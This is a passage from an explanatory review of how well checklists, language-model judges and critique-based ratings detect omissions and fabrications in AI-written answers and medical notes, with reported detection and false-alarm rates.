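Both fact-listing methods flagged far more notes of each kind than they had in the constructed test. The constructed notes lacked at most one fact from the researchers' list, while real notes leave out many things. The four-step version checked about as many facts per note as it had in the constructed test, but judged an average of 2.0 absent, up from 1.1.

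The single request flagged notes that scored below 10. At least 90% of the intact constructed notes scored 10, but only 56% of the real notes without a confirmed fault did, so nearly half of those were flagged. With the threshold lowered to 8, false alarms fell to 5.2% and the request caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions. But the researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so it might do worse on others.

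Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions. The panel in *One note in three* confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. It may have rejected many omissions as trivial, or had the same difficulty as the judges. The detection rates are uncertain too, because many of the 87 notes had other faults that could have triggered a flag. But the four-step version names the fact behind each flag. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged correctly, that fact appeared to match an omission the panel had confirmed, judging by overlap in wording.

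### What a checklist can miss

In 57 of the notes in the constructed test, the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. In the sore-throat example, the allergies section might be empty while the plan says to avoid penicillin because of an allergy. The four-step version flagged none of these notes, and the single request flagged four. It is debatable whether such notes should be flagged, because a careful reader could still find the fact. When the fact was missing from the whole note, the single request flagged 53% of the notes, so its overall rate of 36.9% understates how well it finds complete omissions.

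A checklist of required facts also can't reveal an invented one. If the sore-throat note reported a chest examination that never took place, every answer in the table would stay the same. When comparing twins with added or altered facts, the four-step version scored only 0.66 on average, lower than any of the eight designs without a list. Fox and colleagues recommend running a separate check for unsupported statements alongside the checklist.

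Longer lists can flag too many notes. Another method in the study listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, including 98.7% of the intact notes. A usable list therefore requires judging which facts matter, and those judgments vary. Two language models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance. Graders agreed much more when they had written criteria. But when the physician regraded ten facts that had triggered flags, the physician judged only one critical at first, and six after reconsidering.

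The person or model writing a checklist can leave things out too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models were shown 15 words and had to pick every one that fit a simple rule. The largest Qwen model got an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, but 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 without reasoning and 0.98 with it, presumably because reasoning let it apply the rule to each word in turn.

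No such rule generates the facts that a good answer to an open question needs. Writing tests for a computer program is a closer comparison, because the writer must work out from a description what a correct program should do. On that task, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

A source text makes it much easier to list the facts. In the medical study, the fact-listing model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. Someone checking the paracetamol answer has no transcript, so the list would depend on what its writer knew about the drug.

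Even a complete list can be a poor measure of overall quality. TREC assessors sometimes preferred the report that covered fewer required facts. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' rubric scores recovered the intended order of documents far less well than their direct comparisons did. A clear document and a confusing one get the same total score if both contain the listed items.

### Asking the judge to write down what is missing

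Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, propose a rating method without a list. A person or a language model writes down what an answer lacks. Software then turns the answer and the criticism into two long lists of numbers, a and c, that represent their meanings. The rating is the cosine similarity of the two:

rating = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The rating ranges from −1 to 1, and an answer gets 1 if the judge finds nothing missing. Stranges and Yang assume that less is missing from an answer when the criticism resembles it more closely.

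This assumption is doubtful. One criticism of the paracetamol answer without a daily limit might be "It doesn't give the maximum number of tablets in 24 hours." That criticism uses many of the same words as the answer, so it would probably get a fairly high rating. "It doesn't say who discovered the drug" would probably get a lower rating, although the reader needs that fact far less.

In their experiment, a Llama 3 model wrote the criticisms and also gave each answer an ordinary score from 1 to 10. The ordinary scores tied in 42.78% of pairs, and the new ratings tied in 2.00%. Fewer ties could be useful, because developers can't learn a preference from a tie. But almost any score with many decimal places would produce fewer ties, even if the decimals were random.

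The researchers then trained copies of the model on each kind of rating and had GPT-4o mini compare each copy with the original model. The copy trained on the new ratings won 52.0% of 1,000 comparisons and the one trained on ordinary scores won 50.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A copy trained on random ratings won 49.9%.

The researchers did not test human judges. Unlike a single score, written criticisms would at least show which gaps a rater had noticed. But raters would still be answering an open-ended question, and a rater who overlooks every gap gives the answer a perfect rating.

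### Do these aids help people?

The few results for human raters are modestly encouraging. Critiques from a model helped OpenAI's labelers find more planted flaws, and software flags may have helped the clinicians in the *CARE* study highlight more omissions. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate for complete answers. A limited search for trials from 2025 and 2026 found no others that gave raters a list or critique and measured omissions found, false alarms and time taken.

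When software points out a gap, people still have to decide whether the gap is real and whether it matters. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians checked whether an automated judge's flags on medical notes were correct. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study from the same group, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors that the software caught, or the software may have reported many that weren't errors. Its flags would help raters in the first case, but would mostly give them more false alarms to dismiss in the second.
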